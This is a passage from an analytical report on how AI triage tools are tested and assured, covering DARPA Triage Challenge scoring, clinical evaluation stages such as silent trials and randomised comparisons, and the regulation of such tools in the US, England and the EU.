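| 3. Detailed assessment | Injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 60% of evacuation priorities right |
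| 4. Vital signs | Heart rate and breathing rate | Both rates right for three casualties |

The score for finding casualties depends heavily on speed. Every five seconds, a computer counts the casualties found so far and subtracts half a point for each false alarm:

score = 100 × sum over all checks of (found − 0.5 × false alarms) ÷ (casualties × checks)

Suppose a system searches for ten casualties in a 15-minute run. It finds six after three minutes and two more after nine, with one false alarm after six minutes. Each find is weighted by the share of the run remaining, which is 80% for the first six and 40% for the next two. The false alarm is weighted at 60%, and half of that is subtracted. The score is 100 × (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 10 = 53. A system that found all ten people after nine minutes, with no false alarms, would score only 40. The faster system scores higher even though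 it never finds two of the casualties, and medics who rely on its map have no reason to look for them. Some reward for speed is still justified, because people can bleed to death in minutes.

First triage uses the same formula, with correct categories in place of casualties found. The categories are urgent bleeding, urgent airway or breathing trouble, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and dead. DARPA deducts half a point for a wrong category, whatever the mistake. Suppose two systems each assess ten people after one minute and get eight right. One mistakes two people who can walk for people who can't, and the other reports two people with severe bleeding as dead. Both score 56, though the second would score far lower if errors were weighted by harm.

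The 60% benchmark is low compared with people's results. Responders on foot chose the right START colour for 73% of casualties in the studies that Franc and colleagues combined. The comparison is rough because those responders could touch the casualties and used different categories. Still, a team could win the first-triage prize with four in ten categories wrong, whatever the mix of errors.

In the vital-sign test, a heart rate is correct if it is within five beats a minute of the true rate over the previous ten seconds, and a breathing rate is correct if it is within three breaths a minute of the true rate over the previous minute. The heart-rate limit is strict. In the drone experiment by Mösch and colleagues, the typical heart-rate error was 14.3 beats a minute, so only about 27% of the usable readings would have passed if the errors followed a bell curve. The actors vary in how active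 they are, which helps to expose software that always reports a resting pulse. A robot may ask them to keep still, and they comply for up to 30 seconds if they can.

The vital-sign score divides the correct readings by all the readings that were due:

score = 100 × correct ÷ (correct + wrong + missing)

A missing reading scores the same as a wrong one, and evacuation priority is scored the same way. A system that reports 75 beats a minute whenever its sensors fail therefore loses no points by guessing, and will sometimes be right by luck. Leaving the field blank is safer, but a team that did so would score no better than one that guessed.

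### The medic-machine score

The four best teams each went on to two day runs and two night runs with medics. Each team's total counted only its better day run and better night run, and the two teams with the highest totals met in a single championship run. Dropping the worse runs is a normal way to reduce the effect of bad luck in a contest, but it also hides the failures that a safety assessment would look for.

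In these runs, the robots are alone on the course for ten minutes before the medics may enter. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury has a preset time after which nobody can save them. A casualty counts as treated if a medic arrives with enough time left to treat the injury. DARPA determines this by tracking the medics' positions, so the score doesn't depend on how well they treat anyone.

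The score combines five results, each between 0 and 1:

score = 100 × (0.20 × treated in time + 0.25 × location + 0.25 × first triage + 0.15 × evacuation priority + 0.15 × evacuation selection)

"Treated in time" is the share of casualties due to die during the run whom a medic reaches soon enough. Location and first triage use the formulas from the component tests, with 25 minutes for location and 15 for first triage. Evacuation priority is the share of casualties given the correct priority out of four. For evacuation selection, the system selects who should leave on the first vehicles, which have between four and 12 seats, and the score is the share of seats given to top-priority casualties. A team also gets 15 bonus points if its robots steer themselves for at least 60% of the run.

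In this invented example, two teams differ only in how many people the medics save and in how they steer their robots.

| | Team A | Points | Team B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated in time | 9 of 12 | 15.0 | 3 of 12 | 5.0 |
| Location | 0.60 | 15.0 | 0.60 | 15.0 |
| First triage | 0.40 | 10.0 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
| Evacuation priority | 0.60 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| Evacuation selection | 5 of 8 seats | 9.4 | 5 of 8 seats | 9.4 |
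| Score before bonus, rounded | | 58 | | 48 |
| Autonomy bonus | No | 0 | Yes | 15 |
| Final score | | 58 | | 63 |

Team B wins, although its medics reach six fewer of the people who are dying. The bonus is 15 points, as much as a team would gain by raising the share treated in time from 25% to 100% (75% of 20 points). One sensible reason to reward autonomy is that medics at a real incident have no spare hands to steer robots. The bonus may have made little difference in practice. To qualify for the medic runs, every team had to show the same degree of autonomy in the first three component tests, so both finalists may have earned it.

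The weights are a bigger problem for anyone using the score as evidence about medics. Of the 100 basic points, 80 depend on reports that the machine submits and only 20 on whether a medic reached someone in time. Most of the first-triage score also accumulates before the medics enter at minute ten, because it covers the first 15 minutes. A correct category submitted at minute 12 earns a fifth of what it would have earned at the start. This scoring suits a market where the police hold everyone at the cordon, but it measures what the machine does before the medics arrive more than how well they work together.

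The casualties' condition also stays fixed for the first ten minutes, so the head start does not harm them. Under DARPA's definition, someone in the urgent-bleeding category needs treatment within five minutes. In a real explosion, some of these people would die before the medics went in. The share of casualties treated in time could therefore be much higher in the competition than at a real incident with the same delay.

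### Who could correct the machine

DARPA prohibited team members from helping the software with triage. They could not mark an area of interest, take a photo, or confirm or reject a category that the system proposed. A human supervisor could steer a robot, watch the base station and stop a robot in an emergency, but could not submit a report by hand. This makes the results more credible, because no engineer who knew the system's weaknesses could correct its answers.

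The medics received the system's output on a phone mounted on the chest. At a minimum, the display had to show each casualty's location, whether the case was urgent, and whether there was severe bleeding or respiratory distress. Medics had at least an hour with the team beforehand to learn to use it. Teams could choose whether to let medics send corrections back to the system.

This minimum display can show much less than the second casualty card for the man against the wall. It does not have to include how old or uncertain a finding is, what the sensors missed, or whether the software inferred the finding. DARPA did require an image with every report that a team submitted for scoring, and asked that the image support the report's contents. It did not require teams to show the medic the same image, though that would have been an obvious next step and some teams may have done it.

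The medic still decides whom to walk to, so there is a human in the loop for treatment. But the score doesn't record whether the medic followed good advice or rejected bad advice. If the phone marks a bleeding woman as non-urgent and the medic treats her anyway, the triage category is wrong but the team still gets credit for treating her. If the medic follows the phone's advice and walks past, the team loses that credit, but so does a team whose medic was too far away. The competition therefore produces neither a switch rate nor a keep rate. Researchers could estimate both by comparing the medics' tracked routes with what their phones showed at each moment.

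### What simulated casualties can stand in for

Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, writes that triage is hard to improve partly because organisers can't arrange a disaster to test a robot. With simulated casualties, organisers know every injury in advance, so nobody has to reconstruct the correct triage category from hospital records. All the teams can face the same scenario, and a wrong answer harms no one.

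Simulation works best for testing whether a system can find people, because a camera that can't see an actor behind a car wouldn't see a real casualty there either. It also works fairly well for testing pulse measurement at a distance, because the software has to match the actor's actual heart rate. However, an actor can get a fast pulse by running, while a casualty with a fast pulse from blood loss also has less blood flowing to the skin, which leaves a camera less to measure.

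Injuries are harder to simulate. As with ATRACT's cadets, the actors' pulse and breathing don't match their injuries. These tests therefore can't show whether a system that combines signs, such as Team Chiron's Bayesian network, links them in medically correct ways, and the system might score better if it ignored those links.

DARPA's definitions also favour signs that an actor or make-up artist can produce. Severe bleeding means visible external bleeding, or blood on at least four parts of the body. Someone bleeding internally but still breathing normally would count as non-urgent. Breathing rate alone counts as respiratory distress only above 35 breaths a minute, while the UK's Major Incident Triage Tool puts an adult in the top category above 23.

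A casualty counts as dead if the chest doesn't move and the person doesn't respond, but someone with a blocked airway could also meet this definition. Software trained to match it would learn to label some living people as dead, which is one of the most dangerous errors in triage.

The evacuation priorities have a similar gap. A casualty counts as having abnormal alertness only if both speech and movement are abnormal. Someone who talks nonsense but moves normally counts as having normal alertness, and if they can walk, the correct answer is "routine", the lowest priority. NARU's trainers would treat the confused speech as a warning sign. An ambulance service would need its own clinicians to relabel such cases before using the competition's results.

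Some of the scoring is also too lenient for injuries that a medic needs to locate. DARPA accepts reports that place an injury on the wrong side of the body. A medic will notice at once if the system reports a lost right arm when the left is missing. But DARPA lists front and back along with left and right, so reporting a back wound as a chest wound appears to count as correct too. For the man against the wall, that error could lead the medic to look for the wound in the wrong place.

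Teams also practised at workshops with similar scenes and simulated injuries, so their software may have learned to recognise fake blood or the way actors lie on the ground. The first two competitions took place in Georgia. Moving the final to Texas meant that software couldn't benefit from having learned the look of the Georgia site, but it doesn't show whether the software would recognise real wounds.

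### RoboScout's win

The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the championship and its $1.5 million prize after coming third in 2024 and second in 2025. The scenario was a tornado that had just struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties. Violante describes people trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, slumped in cars, lying on the ground or walking around asking for help. The team used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

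The University of Maryland's *Robots to the Rescue* describes a design in which medical personnel set up drones, robots and a base station when they arrive. An operator launches drones with ordinary and thermal cameras, and each person the drones identify appears on a map.

RoboScout's opponent was probably Team Chiron. Only two teams could compete in the championship, and on 13 November, the day it was held, Targeted News Service carried an announcement that Chiron had reached the final round.

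RoboScout won by outscoring one other team on one course, and DARPA set no minimum accuracy for the grand prize itself. The win doesn't show how many of the 54 people the system put in the right category or how many severe injuries it missed. DARPA's list of results has scores for 2024 and 2025 but none for the final. Even a perfect run would be limited evidence. If 18 of the 54 casualties had been severe and the system had missed none, the true undertriage rate could still be as high as 15%.

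In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Josh Gaus, who leads drone engineering for the RoboScout team, says people are good at recognising unusual cases, while robots miss anything that was absent from their training data. He recommends deciding which tasks suit each, and says drones are good at providing a general picture of the scene, for example.

### The missing run without an aid

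According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, the medic runs are meant to find out how autonomous sensing can help medics triage more accurately and quickly. To measure that help, researchers need to know how well medics perform without it. DARPA's rules describe no run in which medics search a comparable course without a team's system. DARPA may have held such runs outside the scored programme, but researchers can't make the comparison from the competition scores.

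The winning team's score would be the same whether its system saved lives or led to more deaths. Suppose medics using the system reach nine of twelve dying casualties. If similar medics with no system would have reached seven, the system saved two people. If they would have reached ten, it led to one more death, perhaps because the medics spent time reading the phone or followed a wrong icon.

A fair comparison would need different medics or new casualty positions for each run, because anyone who has searched a course once knows where to look. The medics without the aid should start immediately in some runs and wait ten minutes in others, because a drone causes no delay if it searches while the police are holding everyone back, but delays treatment by ten minutes if medics who could go in have to wait for it. If medics reached 60% of dying casualties unaided and 75% with the aid, researchers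 would need about 150 such casualties in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 12 per run, that is at least 13 runs with the aid and 13 without.

Teams in the competition have shown that drones and ground robots can enter a dark, smoky scene without an internet connection, locate people and send findings to a medic's phone in time for the medic to act. An ambulance service therefore has good reason to try such a system for finding casualties, provided that medics still search the places where the map is empty. The published results do not justify using the system's triage categories to decide who waits, because they include no undertriage rate and no comparison with medics working alone.

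## How hospital triage support is assured

The accepted process for evaluating hospital software includes comparing staff who use a tool with staff who work without it, a comparison missing from the DARPA results. Several stages come before this comparison, so that few patients are exposed to a tool that nobody has checked for faults. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing heart drugs, describes a six-stage version of this process that suits triage equally well. The table merges the first two stages, which both use past records.

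| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Developers run the tool on old cases, including some from other hospitals and later years | Poor accuracy, weak results for some groups | Whether the same data arrive in time in live care |
| Silent running | The tool processes live patients, but staff don't see its output | Missing or late data, changes in patients or equipment | How staff respond to the advice |
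| Early supervised use | A few staff use the tool under close observation | Confusing displays, automation bias, disrupted work | Whether patients are better off |
| Comparative trial | Chance decides when staff get the tool's advice | Better or worse decisions and outcomes | Rare harms, other hospitals, later years |
| Monitoring | The hospital keeps checking results after release | Declining accuracy, safety incidents | What would have happened without the tool |

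### From old records to silent running

Past records are cheap and plentiful, but testing a tool on them can overstate how well it performs. A triage nurse decides within minutes of a patient's arrival, while the finished record may include a blood test from two hours later. If developers let the tool use that test, it will score well on old cases but lack the result when the nurse has to decide.

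Silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, exposes this kind of fault without affecting anyone's care. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, silent running also shows the real mix of patients, variation in how staff collect data and everyday working conditions, which old records may not capture.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked, swollen kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 on past cases but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in silent running. The team found changes in the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The second dataset matters because the corrections could have fitted the model only to the failures the team had already seen.

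A good silent trial also measures how quickly the tool answers and how often patients are unlike any in its training data. Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review, which found that teams differ widely in how they run these trials and what they measure. A seller's statement that a tool "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without details of the trial's methods and measurements.

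### Early use under observation

Once staff can see the advice, the test also covers their behaviour. DECIDE-AI, a guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers reports on this early stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for a larger trial, and reports that 151 experts helped agree it. Human factors are the ways that people, tools and working conditions affect one another. For example, a nurse may miss a recommendation because it appears after she has moved to the next patient.

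The DECIDE-AI checklist has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. One item requires researchers to describe the intended users, how the tool will fit into care, and what current practice is without it. The checklist sets no performance thresholds, so a team could complete every item while reporting that nurses accepted all of the tool's wrong advice.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two companion guidelines for the next stage, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for reports of trial results. It also advises researchers to record from the start how clinicians review and override advice, without waiting until the model has proved accurate.

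Early studies are small, so they can miss rare faults. Among 200 patients, observers have a 98% chance of seeing a display fault at least once if it affects one patient in 50, but an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000.

### A triage tool in three emergency departments

In an emergency department, a nurse gives each arriving patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. According to *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, studies have found that this level is wrong in 14.5% to 33% of cases, even when nurses use validated scales.

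*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that three US departments introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and existing conditions to estimate the risk of three outcomes: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 for high risks of the first two, and uses the chance of admission to separate levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level and a short written explanation within seconds, and may choose a different level.

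The researchers compared the 180 days before the tool arrived at each site with the 180 days after, about 170,000 visits in all.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the published figures for the other levels.) More patients went to the fast track for minor problems, and the departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

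These figures show that nurses changed their decisions and that patients moved through faster, but not that the new levels were right. Moving patients out of level 3 is an improvement if they had minor problems, but otherwise it is undertriage, so a buyer also needs to know how many patients in levels 4 and 5 later needed intensive care. A before-and-after design is weaker than a randomised one, since much else can change in a hospital within a year.

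The financial benefit to hospitals is another reason to check for missed emergencies. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs stay fixed as patient numbers grow, or by $0.9 million if each visit costs the same. Their affiliations include three universities and two diagnostics companies, Danaher and Radiometer. When a hospital earns more by moving patients through faster, someone outside its finance department should count the missed emergencies.

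### A randomised trial in ambulance dispatch

A Swedish trial outside the emergency department has the stronger design. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases where one ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. When the dispatcher selected the patients on screen, the computer randomly either marked the one with the highest risk score or, in the control group, calculated the scores but hid them.

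A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS 2, a standard score based on vital signs that the crew measured on arrival. Ties also counted as correct. The researchers had not trained the model to predict this score, so the test didn't favour the model over the dispatchers.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 55.7% |
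| Dispatchers without the score | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the score | 68.3% |
| Always following the score (calculated) | 72.2% |

The tool roughly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance, but the evidence is fragile. The trial included 1,245 such moments instead of the planned 1,500 because the researchers ended it in time for a doctoral thesis. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.63. Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues warn that just changing the random numbers used to fill the gaps could change whether the result is significant.

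The trial also tested a confidence signal like those proposed for a casualty card, a mark that was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. The model picked the right patient in 78.5% of cases marked red and 67.4% of those marked orange, so the colours carried useful information. Yet dispatchers ignored the difference, following red marks 81.7% of the time and orange ones 80.3%, and only a study with real users could have revealed this.

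Some dispatchers may also have tried to get around the trial's group assignments. In 350 cases, the same patients were entered into a new comparison before any ambulance had left, and 200 of these had first been assigned to the control group. The researchers suspect that staff repeated the request hoping to see the score, although it would be years before anyone knew whether the score helped.

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomised 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard triage scales. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with one of the scales, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. Although the trial was randomised, it is hard to see how a better order of seeing patients could alone have so large an effect. Other hospitals should repeat the trial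 before anyone relies on its results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined later independent tests and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the model performed as expected at some hospitals but worse than chance (an AUC of 0.5) at one or more.

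One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's warnings partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which drops this approach, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can learn from each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found that it performed better than the old version at all four.

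| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. Epic advises against using scores from that period, so the AUC does not measure performance for these patients, who made up nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases.

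False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, also argue for local evaluation.

Replacing a weak model takes time. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

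### Monitoring after release

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or working habits change. In the Swedish trial, a committee regularly compared the model's scores with the vital signs that crews later recorded. The committee suspected a decline early on, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again in June 2024, when a second site joined, and found no steady decline after the updates.

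Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the advice, because the tool then affects the outcomes used to judge it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so a false alarm could be counted as a success. A correct alert can also be counted as a false alarm if early treatment prevents the illness. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests the first effect was small there. The Swedish researchers partly avoided the problem by keeping a control group whose scores stayed hidden.

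Few hospitals have published evidence of how they monitor, adapt or retire AI models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers recommending clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of what organisations do in practice.

### Approval as a medical device

Device approval is a separate legal step, and a product can pass it without completing all five stages. In the United States, software that fails any of the FDA's exemption criteria, including independent review, counts as a device. The FDA's requirements then depend on the device's risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. In the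 EU, manufacturers must meet the Medical Device Regulation and apply a CE mark. An independent organisation called a notified body checks their evidence for all but the lowest-risk software.

Regulatory authorisation shows that a manufacturer has met the legal requirements for a device's stated use, but it rarely shows whether patients benefit. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports an analysis by Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three devices for clinical effectiveness. Many of the others may work well, but a hospital can't infer that from their authorisation.

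### Hazard logs in England

England also has two mandatory safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital must then assess the risks in its own setting.

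The central document is the hazard log, a running list of ways the software could contribute to harm. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to record how each hazard is detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, and requires its versions to be dated or numbered. A safety case report then presents the argument, based on the log, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Below is an invented entry for an emergency-department tool.

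| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends level 4 for a patient with sepsis |
| Cause | The nurse has not entered a temperature, and the tool assumes a normal one |
| Possible harm | Treatment starts hours late |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood medium |
| Manufacturer's control | The tool gives no recommendation until it has every vital sign |
| Hospital's control | A nurse rechecks waiting patients every hour |
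| Evidence | Software test results, and an audit of 200 waiting patients |
| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood very low |
| Monitoring | Monthly count of level 4 and 5 patients who later need intensive care |

Two standards are useful because neither organisation controls the whole hazard: the manufacturer can't make a nurse recheck patients, and the hospital can't rewrite the software. If the hospital is short of nurses and drops the hourly check, the "very low" rating is no longer justified and someone has to reopen the entry.

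The log omits any hazard that nobody thought of. A model can also drift without any change to the software, so the likelihood in an old entry may become wrong while the entry still looks complete. NHS England cites AI that supports clinical decisions as one reason for revising both standards. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Both the American triage tool and the Swedish dispatch tool fit these descriptions. The Act excludes purely military systems.

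Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Article 14 also requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, a hospital using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and report serious incidents.

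These duties describe what an overseer must be able to do, but the Act sets no minimum for how often overseers must catch errors. The Swedish dispatchers had full authority to override the tool, but they hardly used its confidence marks to decide when to do so. To know whether its oversight works, a hospital still has to measure the keep rate and the switch rate.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the new dates:

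- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation.

A triage tool can belong to both groups, since it may be both a medical device and a listed triage system. Its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date unless a regulator confirms the later one. The amendments also let the Commission remove duplicate duties where product law already gives equal protection.

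According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if it is substantially modified afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older tool indefinitely without these protections if the tool is not substantially modified.

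### What this path takes for granted

Assuring triage support requires records of which patients were really ill. The Swedish trial admitted only patients with a valid personal identification number, so that researchers could link each phone call to ambulance and hospital records. Each vital sign was missing from 11% to 14% of the ambulance records, and adding data from hospital records reduced this to under 5%.

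Hospital staff have many chances to correct an early triage mistake, though it can still do harm. A patient given the wrong triage level on arrival will usually see another nurse, then a doctor. The Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the typical Michigan patient had 93 scores during a stay.

The kidney model failed partly because the image format had changed. Hospital equipment stays in known rooms and a known team maintains it, so the hospital can record when it replaces a scanner or updates its software and then repeat the tests.

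Trained colleagues nearby can act as a safeguard in hospital triage support. Swedish dispatchers discussed each choice with the nurses who had taken the calls. In the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, some doctors asked for a senior opinion when given unsafe advice. Both practices need a second qualified person with time to talk.

**Enough cases to detect drift.** Suppose a tool used to flag 90% of severe patients and now flags 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard, a hospital needs roughly this many severe patients from each period:

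n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new shares of severe patients flagged. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 severe patients. The three American departments together see about 500 patients a day, so if 2% are severe, 200 severe patients take 20 days to arrive. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 87%, takes about 1,770 severe patients, or six months. A single department with 50 visits a day would need 200 days to detect the larger fall and nearly five years to detect the smaller one.

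## What changes when the casualty is assessed by drone or robot

A hospital can usually find out whether its triage tool was right, because the patient stays in the building and staff keep adding to the record. A drone that films forty people in a market doesn't record their names, and ambulances then take them to several hospitals, so its assessments are harder to check against what happened to each person. Other conditions that assurance depends on in hospitals are also weaker outdoors. The last column of the table covers published work on ATRACT and the DARPA competition systems, but armed forces may hold unreleased results.

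| Condition | Hospital | Drone or robot | Extra evidence needed | Produced so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True injury status | Charts, tests and outcomes | Actors and manikins | Footage of real casualties matched to hospital records | No |
| Feedback after use | Staff can follow the patient | Casualties scatter, often unnamed | Outcomes linked to each drone record | No |
| Consent and privacy | Staff can usually ask the patient or a relative | Cameras film people who can't answer | Rules for keeping footage, and people's reactions to the drone | Written consent from volunteers only |
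| Denominator | Registered patients | Includes people nobody found | Estimates of how many people a search misses | In exercises only |
| Second look | Within minutes or hours | Perhaps none for hours | How quickly findings go out of date | No |
| Input | Fixed, maintained instruments | Moving cameras, smoke, darkness | Error rates for each condition | In part |
| Connection | Wired network, staff nearby | Delay or loss | Exercises with planned link failures | In part, in runs without internet |
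| Hostile interference | Attacks on the network as a whole | Jamming and false orders | Tests by people trying to deceive the system | No |
| Physical danger | Almost none from software | Crashes, rotors, collisions | Thousands of recorded approaches to people | No |

The hospital column describes what hospitals can do, though many developers have done less. Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, found that most AI systems for trauma, both in hospitals and before arrival, are still proofs of concept with little external validation. But hospital developers can often improve the evidence with existing records, while drone developers have to create those records first.

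### Who was really hurt, and what happened to them

ATRACT's developers and the DARPA teams know each casualty's true injury only because somebody scripted it. To test the software on real injuries, an ambulance service could run a silent trial at ordinary road crashes and later compare the software's suggestions with the hospital's findings. If the service filmed two crashes a week and one in four had a severely injured casualty, it would record about 26 severe cases a year. Even if the software missed none of them, collecting the 59 cases needed to support an undertriage rate below 5% would take more than two years. Several services could finish sooner by pooling their footage, but crashes would still provide little evidence about blast wounds.

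Battlefield footage is harder to get. Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to ask wounded soldiers or civilians for consent to use their images, since many will be unconscious or in critical condition. The ATRACT team also couldn't generate pictures of wounds with large language models, because the models' safeguards blocked this. The team tried to collect images of men and women of different ages and skin tones. But the published experiments used young cadets, and Ahmad and colleagues thank the cadets of a single school, so the tests can't show whether collecting more varied images reduced bias.

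Feedback after use requires someone to know which hospital patient was casualty 17. A responder who reaches him could scan a numbered wristband, which would link the drone's record to his later diagnosis. Even then, learning would be slow. Detecting a ten-percentage-point fall in the share of severe casualties flagged after a software update would take about 200 severe casualties before the update and 200 after it. With ten per incident, that means 20 incidents before and 20 after. No single city should expect that many, so services would need a shared register. ATRACT's checklist includes having people verify the system's false positives and false negatives, which they can do only if they learn how each casualty fared.

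Whether consent is needed depends on how the video is used. European data protection law allows the use of health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, which would cover a medic viewing an unconscious casualty on a screen. Keeping the same video to train a model needs a separate justification. Researchers in emergency medicine sometimes use deferred consent, asking the patient or a relative afterwards, but a drone also films bystanders and the dead. ATRACT's cadets gave written consent before filming, but that approach only works for volunteers.

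People's feelings about drones can also distort the data. Mohajer-Bastami, Ong and colleagues, in *The role of drones in delivering emergency medical and surgical support*, warn that civilians in war zones often see drones as weapons or surveillance tools. Someone who freezes or hides when a drone arrives will not wave at it, so SALT's opening step would count that person among those who can't respond. Exercises with briefed actors won't expose this problem, so testers would need participants who haven't heard what the drone is for, with staff nearby to stop the test if anyone panics.

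### Finding everyone, then looking again

Suppose there are ten severe casualties in a market. The drone never finds two of them, and the decision aid gives one of the other eight too low a priority. Undertriage among the people found is 12.5%, but three of the ten severe casualties are waiting when they shouldn't be. Hospitals rarely have to consider this difference, because a patient who registers at the desk is on the list whatever the software does.

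In an exercise, the organisers know how many people they placed. At a real incident, responders could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals, which compares two separate searches:

estimated total = found by first search × found by second search ÷ found by both

If a drone finds 30 people, a ground robot finds 32, and 25 of those people are found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 32 ÷ 25, or about 38. The two searches found 37 different people, so perhaps one is still missing. The method assumes that people the drone misses are no harder than others for the robot to find. Rubble hides people from both, so the true number missing may well be higher. Responders could therefore use the estimate to justify continuing a search, but never to justify ending it.

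Limited evidence suggests that drones help find casualties. Mohajer-Bastami and colleagues cite work from Spain in which surveying a mass casualty scene by drone before the ambulances arrived helped find more injured people than earlier methods did. This supports using drones to search for people, but it doesn't address whether software can triage them.

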